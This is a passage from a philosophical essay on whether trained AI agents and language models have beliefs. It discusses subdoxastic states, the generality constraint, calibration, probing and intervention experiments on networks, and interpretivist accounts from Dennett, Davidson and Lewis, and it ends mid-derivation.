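Some states meet the second premise's conditions fairly well and still don't seem to be beliefs. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, gave the example of grammar. Speakers can tell at once whether a new sentence is grammatical, presumably by using stored information about the language, but they can't state the rules. Depth perception is similar. The psychologist Béla Julesz showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye, with a section of one copy shifted sideways. They saw that section in front of or behind the rest. Their visual systems must have measured the shift, but the viewers didn't know there was one. Stich calls such states, which help to cause beliefs without being beliefs, "subdoxastic."

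He found two differences. The first is access, meaning that an adult who believes something can normally say so when asked, or at least become aware of it. The second is that beliefs are inferentially integrated, so almost any belief can combine with almost any other to produce new ones. Suppose you believe that if a certain grammatical rule holds, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken if you also believe the rule holds, but not if your brain only stores the rule for processing speech.

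A delivery robot that can't talk fails the test of access, and so do the patients with blindsight whom Kearney and Pilarski discuss in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*. These patients do better than chance at certain visual tasks but don't believe their answers are accurate, so information guides their behaviour without the corresponding belief.

Researchers could look for integration even in a robot that cannot speak. Suppose an internal state encodes the robot's 0.3 probability that the left corridor is blocked, and affects which corridor it enters. If the state also affects whether the robot charges its battery first, in case it has to turn back, and whether it warns another robot, then the state is beginning to work like a belief. If it affects only the choice of corridor, it is closer to a stored rule of grammar. Agents trained for one narrow task will probably show little integration,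 because they make few kinds of decisions that the information could affect.

Gilbert Harman denied that there is an important boundary. He argued that perception is inference starting from the stimulation of the retina, and that whatever serves as a premise in inference is a belief, so even retinal stimulations are beliefs. Stich replied that perception may well involve inference, but that if it does, states other than beliefs can serve as premises. If accessible, integrated states work differently from the rest, calling all of them beliefs would only force psychologists to invent a new word for the accessible, integrated ones. Stich seems right about that, but he treats integration as a matter of how many inferential connections a state has, so his distinction allows cases in between.

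Another reply is that human beliefs don't meet the standard either. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* considers people whose behaviour conflicts with what they say. It argues that the states people put into words are less sophisticated than philosophers suppose and the states behind their other behaviour are more sophisticated, so both are equally good candidates for belief.

The most serious objection to the second premise comes from a later paper also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. It separates Stich's two tests by imagining someone who is disposed to judge consciously that a rule of grammar holds, but not to draw any conclusion about Chomsky from it. The paper says that beliefs differ from subdoxastic states in how they are connected to conscious experience. If that connection is what makes a state a belief, responding to evidence and guiding action are not enough,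 and the second premise is false. Defenders of the premise can answer that they are using a functional concept of belief, the one people use to explain and predict what others do. That concept is useful, but it doesn't settle whether a robot believes things in the way a conscious person does.

### Recombining the parts of a thought

The philosopher Gareth Evans proposed another condition, the generality constraint. As *The generality of particular thought* describes it, anyone who can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, for a reasonable range of other properties and things. For example, someone who can think that the left corridor is blocked and that the right corridor is flooded can also think that the right corridor is blocked. A prediction head with one output for "left corridor blocked" and another for "right corridor flooded" can't make that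 third prediction. The words in the labels can be recombined, but each output is just a number, so the designers would have to add a third output and train it.

How much this matters depends on how strict the generality constraint should be. *The generality of particular thought* rejects Evans's strong version and defends a weaker one. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, argues against Carruthers's earlier work that honeybees do not satisfy the constraint. Carruthers (2012), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, distinguishes several versions and argues that the well-motivated ones support the view that invertebrates have concepts. A bee that follows another bee's dance can fly a combination of direction and distance that it has never flown before, which is a limited kind of recombination. It seems more sensible to ask how widely an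 agent can recombine what it represents than to demand unlimited recombination.

*Making Meaning* (2019), a companion to Kearney and Pilarski's paper, raises a related worry about agents whose knowledge consists entirely of learned predictions. It uses a theory of signs to argue that such predictions lack generality and so have no meaning apart from other processes. It suggests that an agent might gain generality by using its predictions to build a model of its environment.

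### How much calibration guarantees

A predictor is calibrated if things to which it gives a probability of 0.3 turn out to be true 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Training tends to produce calibration, at least in situations like those in the training data, for a reason that also explains why economists can pay people to be honest about their credences. Suppose someone announces a probability $x$ and receives $1-(1-x)^2$ if the event happens and $1-x^2$ if it doesn't. If their credence is $p$, they expect to receive

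$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)(1-x^2),$$

and this is greatest when $x = p$. Rules with this property are called strictly proper. When engineers train a prediction head with such a rule, the training algorithm adjusts the weights as if to earn the payment. The head moves towards the right probability whether or not the agent has any use for it.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposed four standards for whether an internal state of a language model is belief-like. It recommended looking inside the model partly because language models at the time did little except produce text and nobody could pay them for their forecasts. The standards apply just as well to other trained agents. An agent can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and being well calibrated does very little to meet any of them.

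| Standard | What it requires | What calibration secures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High probabilities for truths and low ones for falsehoods, on questions the agent should be able to answer | Probabilities that match frequencies, but not ones that tell cases apart |
| Coherence | Probabilities that fit together across negations, combinations and rephrasings | Nothing across separate outputs |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding that works across different subjects | Nothing |
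| Use | The agent relies on the state as a belief when it chooses what to do | Nothing |

Since the delivery robot's left corridor is blocked on 30% of days, a predictor that outputs 0.3 every day is perfectly calibrated, with an average squared error of 0.21. A predictor with a camera in the corridor could output 1 on every blocked day and 0 on every clear day, with an error of 0. Both are calibrated, but only the second distinguishes blocked days from clear ones.

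High accuracy can mislead too. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes inside a language model to distinguish true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones, and the probes were highly accurate. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the probes failed when the data included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had evidently picked up something that coincided with truth in the original data. Adding negations to a dataset is easy, but removing every other property that coincides with truth, such as being easy to verify online, would be much harder.

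Kearney and Pilarski found a similar problem in the movements of a robotic arm. They trained two predictors to estimate a discounted sum of the elbow's future angles over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. One prediction rose and fell before the elbow's angle did. The other just followed the current angle, but it had the smaller error, both from moment to moment and over the whole trial. They concluded that accuracy isn't enough to make a prediction knowledge, because a prediction can have low error for poor reasons and philosophers have traditionally required knowledge to be a justified, true belief. They set aside whether a prediction is a belief at all, but their example bears on that question too, because the second predictor's output would make a good belief about where the elbow is now and a poor one about where it is going, although its designers gave it the same label as the first.

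Calibration does not guarantee coherence either. Suppose one output gives "the left corridor is blocked" a probability of 0.3 every day, and a separate output, with access to the camera, gives "the left corridor is clear" a probability of 1 on clear days and 0 on blocked ones. Both can be perfectly calibrated, but their probabilities add up to 1.3 on clear days and 0.3 on blocked ones. An agent that took bets on both at these odds would lose money every day. Coherence is useful to researchers because they can test it without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent agent's probabilities for even and odd add up to 1. Coherence alone is weak evidence of belief, because an output that tracks whether most Westerners believe a statement can be about as coherent as one that tracks whether the statement is true.

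Uniformity is the least convincing of the four as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic, because researchers want a method they can trust on questions whose answers they don't know. They also report some weak evidence against it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that a language model represented the truth of statements about cities differently when the statements contained a negation. But if a robot stored information about doors and corridors in different formats and used both sensibly, it would be odd to say that it had no beliefs about either.

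An agent's use of a prediction connects it to the second premise. In a case imagined by Herrmann and Levinstein, someone asks a language model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its internal activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the representation as a belief. The expected change depends on the model's goals, since a model whose goal was to get its user wet would also need to represent what umbrellas do.

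### A thermostat, a forecast and a severed head

A simple thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms and eventually switches off the heater. A nearby lamp can make the strip bend even when the room is cold. On a generous reading of the second premise, the thermostat has a belief. But it doesn't have a degree of belief, because the bend varies with temperature and not with certainty, and being unsure whether a room is warm is different from being sure that it is lukewarm.

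The thermostat's information also serves only one purpose. A robot that assigns a probability of 0.3 to "the left corridor is blocked" might use that estimate to avoid the corridor when delivering parcels and to enter it when looking for obstructions. A thermostat with a summer setting, which turns on a cooler instead of a heater, does have this flexibility to a very small degree. There may be no sharp line between beliefs and other states. A state is more like a belief the more goals it can serve and the more information it can combine with, and the thermostat's state ranks near the bottom by that measure.

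Next, suppose a household robot's software includes an excellent weather forecast that its policy never uses. It rains on 70% of the days when the forecast gives a 0.7 probability of rain, and the robot hangs the washing outside on all of them. The forecast responds to evidence and can be wrong, but the robot doesn't believe it will rain, just as a man doesn't believe what is printed in a newspaper he is carrying but hasn't opened.

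Someone who has read a forecast of rain might still hang out the washing because they don't mind if it gets wet, but they would act on the forecast if they did mind. So to be a belief, a prediction need not change what an agent does now, but it should change what the agent does if the agent's goals make it relevant. This is hard to test in an agent trained on a single reward. If engineers start penalising a robot that predicts rain for leaving washing out to get wet, further training may connect the prediction to its policy. The robot would then have acquired a belief, which doesn't show that it had one before. A fair test changes the robot's goal while keeping its weights fixed, but many agents have no input for changing their goals.

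Engineers can also connect predictions to action by hand. Kearney and Pilarski mention predictions that inform the control of bionic limbs and industrial laser welding, where engineers specified both what to predict and how the system would use the predictions. These predictions guide action, but on Dretske's account their function comes from the engineers, as the doorbell's comes from its owners.

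The hardest case is a common design in which the prediction head and the policy both read the same internal activity, but the policy never receives the head's output. Deleting the head after training doesn't change the robot's behavior, so the head's output is no more a belief than the unused forecast. But the policy may rely on the activity that the head reads, in which case that activity is the better candidate for the robot's belief, and the head only measures it. Or training may have set aside part of the network for the head alone, with no effect on what the robot does. The head could be equally accurate and calibrated in both cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to change the activity and see whether the robot acts differently.

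## Reading beliefs out of a network

Suppose a light beside the delivery robot's charging dock comes on whenever the left corridor is blocked, but the robot can't see the light from the junction. To find out whether the robot's network still carries the information at the junction, researchers run the robot on many days. Each time it arrives there, they record the activity of its network as a list of numbers, $x$, and note whether the corridor was blocked. They then fit a simple formula:

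$$q = \sigma(w \cdot x + b).$$

Here $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $x$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. A fitting algorithm adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $q$ is high on blocked days and low on clear ones. The researchers then test the formula on days they left out of the fitting.

The formula is a probe. It combines $x$, which comes from the robot, with $w$ and $b$, which come from the researchers, so an output of 0.95 may be due more to the researchers than to the robot.

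### Checking how much the probe contributes

One check is to train the same kind of classifier on the robot's raw observations. A classifier that receives only what the robot sees at the junction can do no better than output 0.3 every day, because the corridor is blocked on 30% of days. A probe that does much better shows that the network has kept information from the dock. A stricter check is to give the classifier the robot's whole history. The network calculates $x$ from that history, so $x$ can't contain more information about the corridor than the history does. If the probe still does better, the network must have done some calculation that the classifier couldn't.

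Researchers can also train the probe on a control task with arbitrary labels, for example by tossing a coin once for each combination of sensor readings. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these labels. If the probe learns them almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones may also come mostly from its own training rather than from what the network represents.

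Neither check shows that the robot uses the information. Researchers need to intervene on the network's activity to test that. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Using probes, they could tell from the network's activity which squares held black or white discs. When they altered the activity so that it indicated a white disc on a square instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited a white disc. A careful experimenter would also make a change of the same size in a random direction for comparison, since any large disturbance might alter the network's moves.

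Even a successful intervention doesn't show that 0.95 is the right number. The network may use $x$ in making choices but give it much less weight as evidence than the probe does. Researchers could test this by altering the network's activity until the probe outputs 0.6, then comparing the robot's choices with those it makes when its real evidence supports 0.6. If the choices match, there is a good case for attributing the probability to the robot.

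### Two hundred facts about capture the flag

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg et al., 2018) reports a well-known early use of probing on a reinforcement learning agent. Researchers at DeepMind trained agents to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena, using only the pixels on the screen and the game's points. The trained agents won more often than strong human players. The researchers listed 200 yes-or-no facts about the game and trained classifiers to decode each one from the agent's recurrent state. If a classifier was accurate enough, they counted the agent as knowing the fact.

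The number of facts the agents knew rose steadily during training, even though nobody had trained them to represent any of these facts. They learned useful facts about the flags before facts about tagging opponents or about a teammate's situation. Some individual neurons responded to a single fact.

The order in which the agents learn facts is better evidence than the final count. If the classifiers are equally powerful at every stage, their power can't explain why more facts can be decoded from later agents. Better players also get into different situations, however, which could account for some of the change. Decoding alone doesn't show that the agents relied on any particular fact when they played, and the 200 questions test for only some of the facts the agents might have learned.

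### Whether trained memories hold the Bayesian belief

Testing whether an agent represents yes-or-no facts doesn't show whether it represents degrees of confidence. A stricter test compares the agent's internal states with the ideal belief of control theory. Researchers often assume that recurrent networks learn this ideal belief. *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability* (2026), for example, describes such networks as "implicit belief state estimators". The mutual information that Lambrechts and colleagues measured is consistent with this assumption but doesn't establish it.

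Kuo, Dabney and colleagues tested the assumption in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), using tasks simple enough to calculate the correct beliefs. In one, an agent faces two doors. It gains 10 if it opens the door with a treasure behind it and loses 100 if it opens the door with a tiger behind it. It can give up 1 to listen for the tiger, but the sound sometimes comes from the wrong door. Suppose the sound is correct 80% of the time. After one sound, opening the apparently safe door yields an average reward of $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12$. After two sounds that agree, the agent's credence that the door is safe should be about 0.94, as with two agreeing signs in the T-maze, and opening it yields about 3.5 on average. An agent that does well at this task must act as if it were tracking the odds.

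Kuo and colleagues trained one network to translate the agent's internal states into correct beliefs, and another to translate correct beliefs into the agent's internal states. Ordinary probing involves only the first translation. They also checked whether actions based on the translated states earned as much reward. Agents trained on reward alone scored close to the best possible on most tasks, but the translation from beliefs to the states of their recurrent layers was poor. This happens if a network has different states for histories that support the same belief. For example, hearing the tiger on the left once supports a credence of 0.8, and so does hearing "left, left, right". If the network's state differs between the two, the belief doesn't determine the state.

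This is a weak objection to the belief reading. Someone who is 80% sure where the tiger is may also remember every sound they heard, and the extra memories don't cast doubt on whether they have that credence. The experiment shows that these agents hadn't learned the most compact summary of their evidence, but having beliefs doesn't require one.

More troublingly, Kuo and colleagues could decode the correct beliefs in a simple gambling task quite accurately from the recurrent states of a network with random weights. A random network can preserve a jumbled record of its history, and a powerful enough decoder can calculate the belief from that record. In that case, only the decoder has computed the probability. Any claim to have found a belief state by decoding therefore needs a comparison with an untrained network.

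Kuo and colleagues also built agents with a separate module that learned only to predict the next observation and reward. The policy received only this module's output. The translations worked much better in both directions, and training the module on reward as well didn't improve them further. The difference could also affect behaviour. The researchers trained agents on a version of the task in which the tiger moves, then made the sounds more reliable. The predictive agents scored about −16 and the reward-only agents about −26. In another task, one lever's payout revealed which of ten others was the most valuable. Agents trained on reward alone learned to pull that lever first but didn't consistently act on what it revealed.

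A network may also store a belief in a form that doesn't look like a probability. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, studied memories that update themselves by multiplying and adding. If the tiger stays put, Bayes's rule becomes simple addition once the odds are expressed as logarithms:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{left} \mid h_t)}{P(\text{right} \mid h_t)} = \log\frac{P(\text{left} \mid h_{t-1})}{P(\text{right} \mid h_{t-1})} + \log\frac{P(o_t \mid \text{left})}{P(o_t \mid \text{right})}.$$

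Each sound from the left adds $\log 4$, or about 1.39, and each sound from the right subtracts it. A running total of 2.77 corresponds to a credence of 0.94. Zhao and colleagues proved that a linear memory can hold the exact belief in this form whenever the hidden state changes deterministically. They constructed the memory themselves, so the proof doesn't show whether training would produce it. But if researchers found this running total in a trained agent, they could convert it to a probability with a fixed formula, without fitting any parameters, so very little of the result could be due to the probe.

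Transformers, the networks behind language models, use a mechanism called attention to combine information from the whole sequence of inputs. Adam Shai and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could recover the geometry of the correct belief states from a transformer's activity. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains such patterns as the result of Bayesian updating limited by what attention can calculate.

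The evidence from more complicated games is less clear. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (*Emergent World Beliefs*, 2025) trained a small transformer on more than two million simulated poker hands. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, with about 80% accuracy, and a two-layer probe reached about 98%. The gap suggests that the two-layer probe computed part of the answer itself. A hand's rank also follows from the visible cards, so a classifier trained directly on the cards might be just as accurate.

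The player's chance of winning is a better test, because it depends on cards the player can't see. The two-layer probe's output had a correlation of 0.59 with estimates from simulations, so it accounted for only about a third of the variation. The information was strongest in the early layers and faded in the later ones. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers keep only what helps to predict the next entry in the record of the game. But early layers are also closest to the input, where a probe can most easily calculate the answer itself. The main experiments include neither an intervention nor a comparison with the raw cards, so they don't show that the network's play depends on a belief about the odds.

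### Learning expectations alongside values

Many agents choose between actions by estimating how much future reward each will bring. The estimate $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then continuing with whatever seems best. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* proves that this estimate alone isn't enough to determine which future the agent expected when it made the estimate. The proof uses a small decision problem in which the agent chooses up or down twice. Going the same way both times earns 2, and changing direction earns 1. Both first moves therefore have a value of 2, so someone who sees only that value can't tell whether the agent will go up twice or down twice.

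The paper concludes that no method applied after training can recover an agent's expected future if several policies are equally good. One reviewer replied that a single counterexample shows only that recovery sometimes fails, which seems right. The example also depends on the observer not knowing the environment. Someone with the full table of values and a map of where each action leads could see that an agent that has gone up will prefer to go up again. The only thing they couldn't see is how the agent breaks the tie at the start.

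The paper's solution is to learn the belief map of expected future visits during training. Each value $Q(s,a)$ has its own map $H(s,a)$, with an entry for every combination of state and action, and after each step the algorithm updates both in the same way:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^*) - Q(s,a)\,]$$

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^*) - H(s,a)\,]$$

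Here $s'$ is the next state, $a^*$ is the action with the highest value there, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the update. The term $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 for the present state and action and 0 everywhere else. If $R$ lists the reward for every state and action, then multiplying each entry of the map by its reward and adding up the results gives the value exactly:

$$H(s,a) \cdot R = Q(s,a).$$

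The proof is by induction. If the values and the map both start at zero, the equation holds at the start, and each update changes both sides by the same amount. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the agent takes a final step worth 2. After one update, the value is 1 and the map's entry for that step is 0.5. After another, they are 1.5 and 0.75. The value is always twice the entry, so the map matches the agent's values even early in training. In the up-or-down problem, the finished maps for the two first moves differ, although the values are equal.

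Consistency doesn't show that $H$ is what the agent expects. If someone swapped the parts of the two maps that describe the second move, the equation would still hold, because both futures are worth 2. The right map is connected to the agent because the map and the values come from the same experience. The agent also chooses by comparing values and never uses the map.

The same reviewer asked what the map adds beyond simulating the policy forward, which means putting the trained agent in a given situation many times and recording what happens. A simulation shows what the agent will do and what will follow, whereas the map shows what the agent's training experience implied would follow. The two differ when that experience was misleading.

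The paper's best example is an agent that learned blackjack from a small, fixed set of recorded hands. With cards adding up to 7 against a dealer's 5, its map gives much more weight to going bust after taking a card than a well-trained agent's map does. The bust would have to come on a later card, since one more card can't take 7 past 21. According to the paper, this expectation explains why the agent sticks too early. Watching the agent play real hands would show that it sticks early, but not that it overestimates its chance of going bust.

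The reviewer accepted that such cases can be constructed but wanted evidence that they matter in realistic settings. Another reviewer asked for an intervention that used the maps to change an agent's behaviour. Editing the map would not change the behaviour, since the agent doesn't use the map. Researchers could instead add training hands that correct the odds of going bust, and see whether the agent starts to take more cards as its map changes. Without such a test, $H$ is best regarded as an accurate account of the experience behind the agent's values. It explains why the blackjack agent values sticking so highly, which a probe fitted to real outcomes might miss, but the agent doesn't use it as a belief.

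The guarantee also fails in deep networks, because the equation is false at their random starting weights. In the paper, a separate network is trained to estimate $H$, and the two networks can generalise differently to situations that neither was trained on.

### Policies that have to act through concepts

Designers can avoid the problem of unused predictions by making the policy act on them. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes agents in which one layer of the network must predict concepts chosen by an expert, and the rest of the network chooses actions from that layer's output. The agents defended a goal in a game of tag. One version could use only the concepts, while another had fewer concepts and a side channel that carried other information. The researchers trained the agents in simulation, tested them on real robots, and then repeated the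 tests while replacing any wrong concept prediction with the correct value.

| Agent | Win rate on real robots | Win rate with corrected concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Five concepts, no side channel | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Same agent, correcting only range, strategy and target | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Three concepts (range, strategy and target) and a side channel | 0.10 | 0 |
| No concept layer | 0.35 | not applicable |

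The rise from 0.25 to 0.95 is strong evidence that the agent uses its concepts, even with only 20 games per test. It had been losing because its concepts were wrong, and it played well once they were corrected. Individual concepts also had the expected effects. In simulation, telling defenders that an opponent was in range made them much more likely to try to tag it.

The comparison in the table can't separate the effect of the side channel from that of missing concepts. The side channel may have let the agent that had it ignore its concepts, but that agent also had no concepts for the opponents' position and orientation, which turned out to matter most. The agent with no side channel didn't improve either when the researchers left those two uncorrected.

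Leakage is still a weakness of these designs. The tag-playing agents' training removes correlations between the concepts and the side channel, but uncorrelated quantities can still contain information about each other. For example, if a concept is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its square is uncorrelated with it but reveals whether it is 0. The penalty on shared information in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* covers such cases, as far as the training algorithm can estimate that information accurately.

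Information can also leak through the concepts. If reward training can adjust the concept layer, it might make the difference between 0.61 and 0.62 stand for something unrelated to the door. *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation* prevents this by never letting reward adjust the belief layer. The probability that such an agent outputs can reasonably be called its own, because the agent both produces the number and acts on it.

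The policy in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) receives two sets of numbers in place of the network's raw memory. The designers intended one set to represent what the agent believes and the other to represent how uncertain it is, but giving the numbers to the policy doesn't determine what they represent. To call one of them a belief that a door is locked, someone would still have to show that it varies with whether the door is locked.

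In the tag game, the "target" concept identifies the opponent that a defender should pursue. Forcing both defenders to have the same target made them win less often, so the agents used the concept. But having opponent A as a target seems more like an aim than a belief about A.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

Chalmers calls the general project "propositional interpretability". A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the left corridor is blocked", and an attitude is a relation to a proposition, such as believing, wanting or supposing it. He proposes a long-term goal of "thought logging", in which a tool would list a system's attitudes as they change. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve it.

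To read beliefs out of a network, we need to know more than which concepts are active. As Chalmers points out, a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. We also need to know whether the network believes a proposition or has it as a goal, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) makes a similar point about trust, which seems to depend on attributing the right beliefs and desires.

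In the draft paper *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?*, Anna Tsvetkov argues that existing experiments don't even establish that networks represent propositions. The Othello network might represent the location of a square and the colour of a disc separately, with the probe combining them. Interventions don't rule this out, since changing one of two separate but associated representations could also change the output.

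Chalmers cites work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues as suggestive evidence that networks combine concepts. When a language model reads that Greg lives in Italy and someone else lives in France, its representations of "Greg" and "Italy" share a component that works like a matching tag. Probes can use the tags to recover who lives where. Tsvetkov replies that tagging two representations doesn't merge them into one, and that nothing in the tags represents the relation of living somewhere.

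Her point about the missing relation is good, but her demand for a single merged representation seems too strong. A spreadsheet can record that Greg lives in Italy by putting "Greg" and "Italy" in separate columns of the same row. If the network itself uses the tags to answer questions about Greg, the combination isn't just something the probe adds. It would be more worrying if the network couldn't distinguish "Greg admires Alice" from "Alice admires Greg".

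Tsvetkov also doubts that researchers can match internal states to particular attitudes. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the patterns for different features overlap, and one state might partly match both a belief about Alice and a desire to visit Peru. This overlap makes attributions uncertain but not necessarily arbitrary. If a network responds differently to two overlapping features, something in it separates them, and interventions can help researchers find out what. She also worries that a thought log would never end, because anyone who believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. This matters less for the belief reading, which concerns one chosen concept at a time.

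Experiments that edit a network show how limited an apparent belief can be. Chalmers describes researchers who altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, so the change affected more than a single sentence. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. By Stich's test of inferential integration, the altered state was something like a belief, though a poorly connected one.

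Probing is particularly bad at telling attitudes apart because researchers train probes to track what is true. Suppose a security robot has the goal that the front door be locked and is good at achieving it. The door will usually be locked when the goal is active, so a researcher using a probe could mistake the goal for an accurate belief. Similarly, a robot comparing routes might briefly represent the left corridor as blocked, without believing it, to work out what it would do if it were. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes an approach on which an attitude requires a state that carries information, can affect what the system does, has content that can be true or false, and plays a certain role. A probe mainly tests whether the state carries information, but believing differs from wanting or supposing in the role the state plays.

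An intervention could help identify the representation's role. Researchers might strengthen the security robot's representation of "the front door is locked" while the door is unlocked. If the representation is a belief, the robot should skip the door on its rounds. If it is a goal, the robot should go and lock the door. If it is a supposition, the robot may briefly consider different plans and then check the door as usual.

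## Inferring beliefs from behaviour

People usually work out what others believe without looking inside their heads. If a woman packs an umbrella, and we assume she wants to stay dry, we conclude that she thinks it may rain. Interpretivism defines belief in terms of this practice, holding that to believe something is to be a system whose behaviour makes the most sense if we attribute that belief to it. An interpretivist could decide from a delivery robot's behaviour whether it believes that the left corridor is blocked, without knowing anything about its network.

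### Dennett, Davidson and Lewis

The best-known version is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, a method of prediction described in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981). The observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The observer starts by assuming that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. Attributing a false belief requires a further explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly believe that a shop is open because he correctly believes that a reliable friend told him so. On Dennett's view, a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this method reliably predicts its behaviour in many situations, and its beliefs are those that the most predictive interpretation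 attributes to it.

Donald Davidson was mainly interested in speakers. Suppose a stranger utters the same unfamiliar sentence whenever it rains. The sentence may mean "it's raining", or it may mean "it's sunny" and the stranger is wrong every time. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter should prefer the reading on which the stranger is mostly right and consistent. He thought interpreters have no alternative, because without a background of agreement they could not identify any beliefs. He also argued that only creatures with language have beliefs. This would exclude the delivery robot, whereas Dennett applies the intentional stance even to clams.

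In his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation", David Lewis asked how all the physical facts about a person, including those about the brain, determine what the person believes, wants and means. Under his version of the principle of charity, we attribute the beliefs and desires the person ought to have given their life history. If the person's evidence was misleading, we attribute the mistakes we would have made in their place. Lewis also identified beliefs with inner states that typically play a certain causal role, so evidence from inside a network bears more directly on belief in his account than in Dennett's.

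### Lecterns, thermostats and real patterns

A common objection to interpretivism is that it attributes beliefs far too widely. Dennett points out that the intentional stance works on thermostats, and even on apple trees, which "want" to blossom in spring and can be more or less cautious about "concluding" that it has arrived. He also considers attributing to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and the desire, above all, to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

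Dennett replies that attributing beliefs to the lectern gives us no predictive power, since we already knew it would stay put and chose the beliefs to fit. Although this reply appeals to what we already knew, Dennett does not think belief depends on the observer's ignorance. In his view, Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would still be missing something objective if they did not see that humans have beliefs. A stockbroker could order 500 shares with many different finger movements and tones of voice, and the effect on the market would be the same. Someone who tracked only particles would not see what these cases have in common.

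In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern in data is real if it allows some description of the data that is shorter than listing every element, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a grid of 900 dots printed as alternating black and white bars, with nine misprints, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. Describing the bars and then listing the misprints takes fewer bits, because ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so the misprints add only 90. Attributing a belief to a person similarly summarises a great deal of behaviour, with some errors. Attributing beliefs to a lectern fails this test, because "it stays put" already describes its behaviour as briefly as possible.

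The thermostat is a less clear case, but a short mechanical rule about its switch seems to capture everything it does. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* attributes beliefs only when they explain a range of behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. Its example is an animal that seeks food in many ways and in response to many signals. No single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "It wants food and does what it thinks will provide food" does. By this standard, a robot that turns right whenever a certain light is on has no beliefs about corridors, however well the light predicts obstructions.

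Several patterns in the same data can pass the test for real patterns. Dennett imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret the same woman. They agree about most of her beliefs, and each dismisses some failed predictions as noise. Their predictions fail on different occasions, but neither observer is more accurate overall. Davidson compared such rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement, because Brown and Jones sometimes predict different actions. But he still holds that no deeper fact need determine which of them has found the woman's real beliefs.

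### One umbrella and several beliefs

Two interpretations can attribute different beliefs to an agent and both always predict its behaviour correctly, because behaviour depends on belief and desire together. Suppose Ana's credence in rain is 0.3 and Ben's is 0.9, but Ana minds getting wet more, with a disutility of 9 for her and 3 for him. Carrying an umbrella has a disutility of 1 for each of them. The expected disutility of going out without one is $0.3 \times 9 = 2.7$ for Ana and $0.9 \times 3 = 2.7$ for Ben. Both therefore take an umbrella, and both would put up with any other nuisance whose disutility is below 2.7 to stay dry.

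New evidence can lead Ana and Ben to act differently. Suppose both see a barometer reading that is nine times as likely on a dry day as on a rainy one. Ana's credence in rain falls to about 0.05, so her expected loss from leaving the umbrella behind is about 0.41, and she leaves it. Ben's credence falls to 0.5, so his expected loss is 1.5, and he takes the umbrella.

But a more careful choice of desires produces a rival to Ana that no evidence about the weather can expose. Let $P(s)$ be her credence in weather $s$, and $u(a,s)$ the value to her of action $a$ in that weather. For any other credences $P'$ that give neither kind of weather a probability of zero, define

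$$u'(a,s) = u(a,s)\,\frac{P(s)}{P'(s)}.$$

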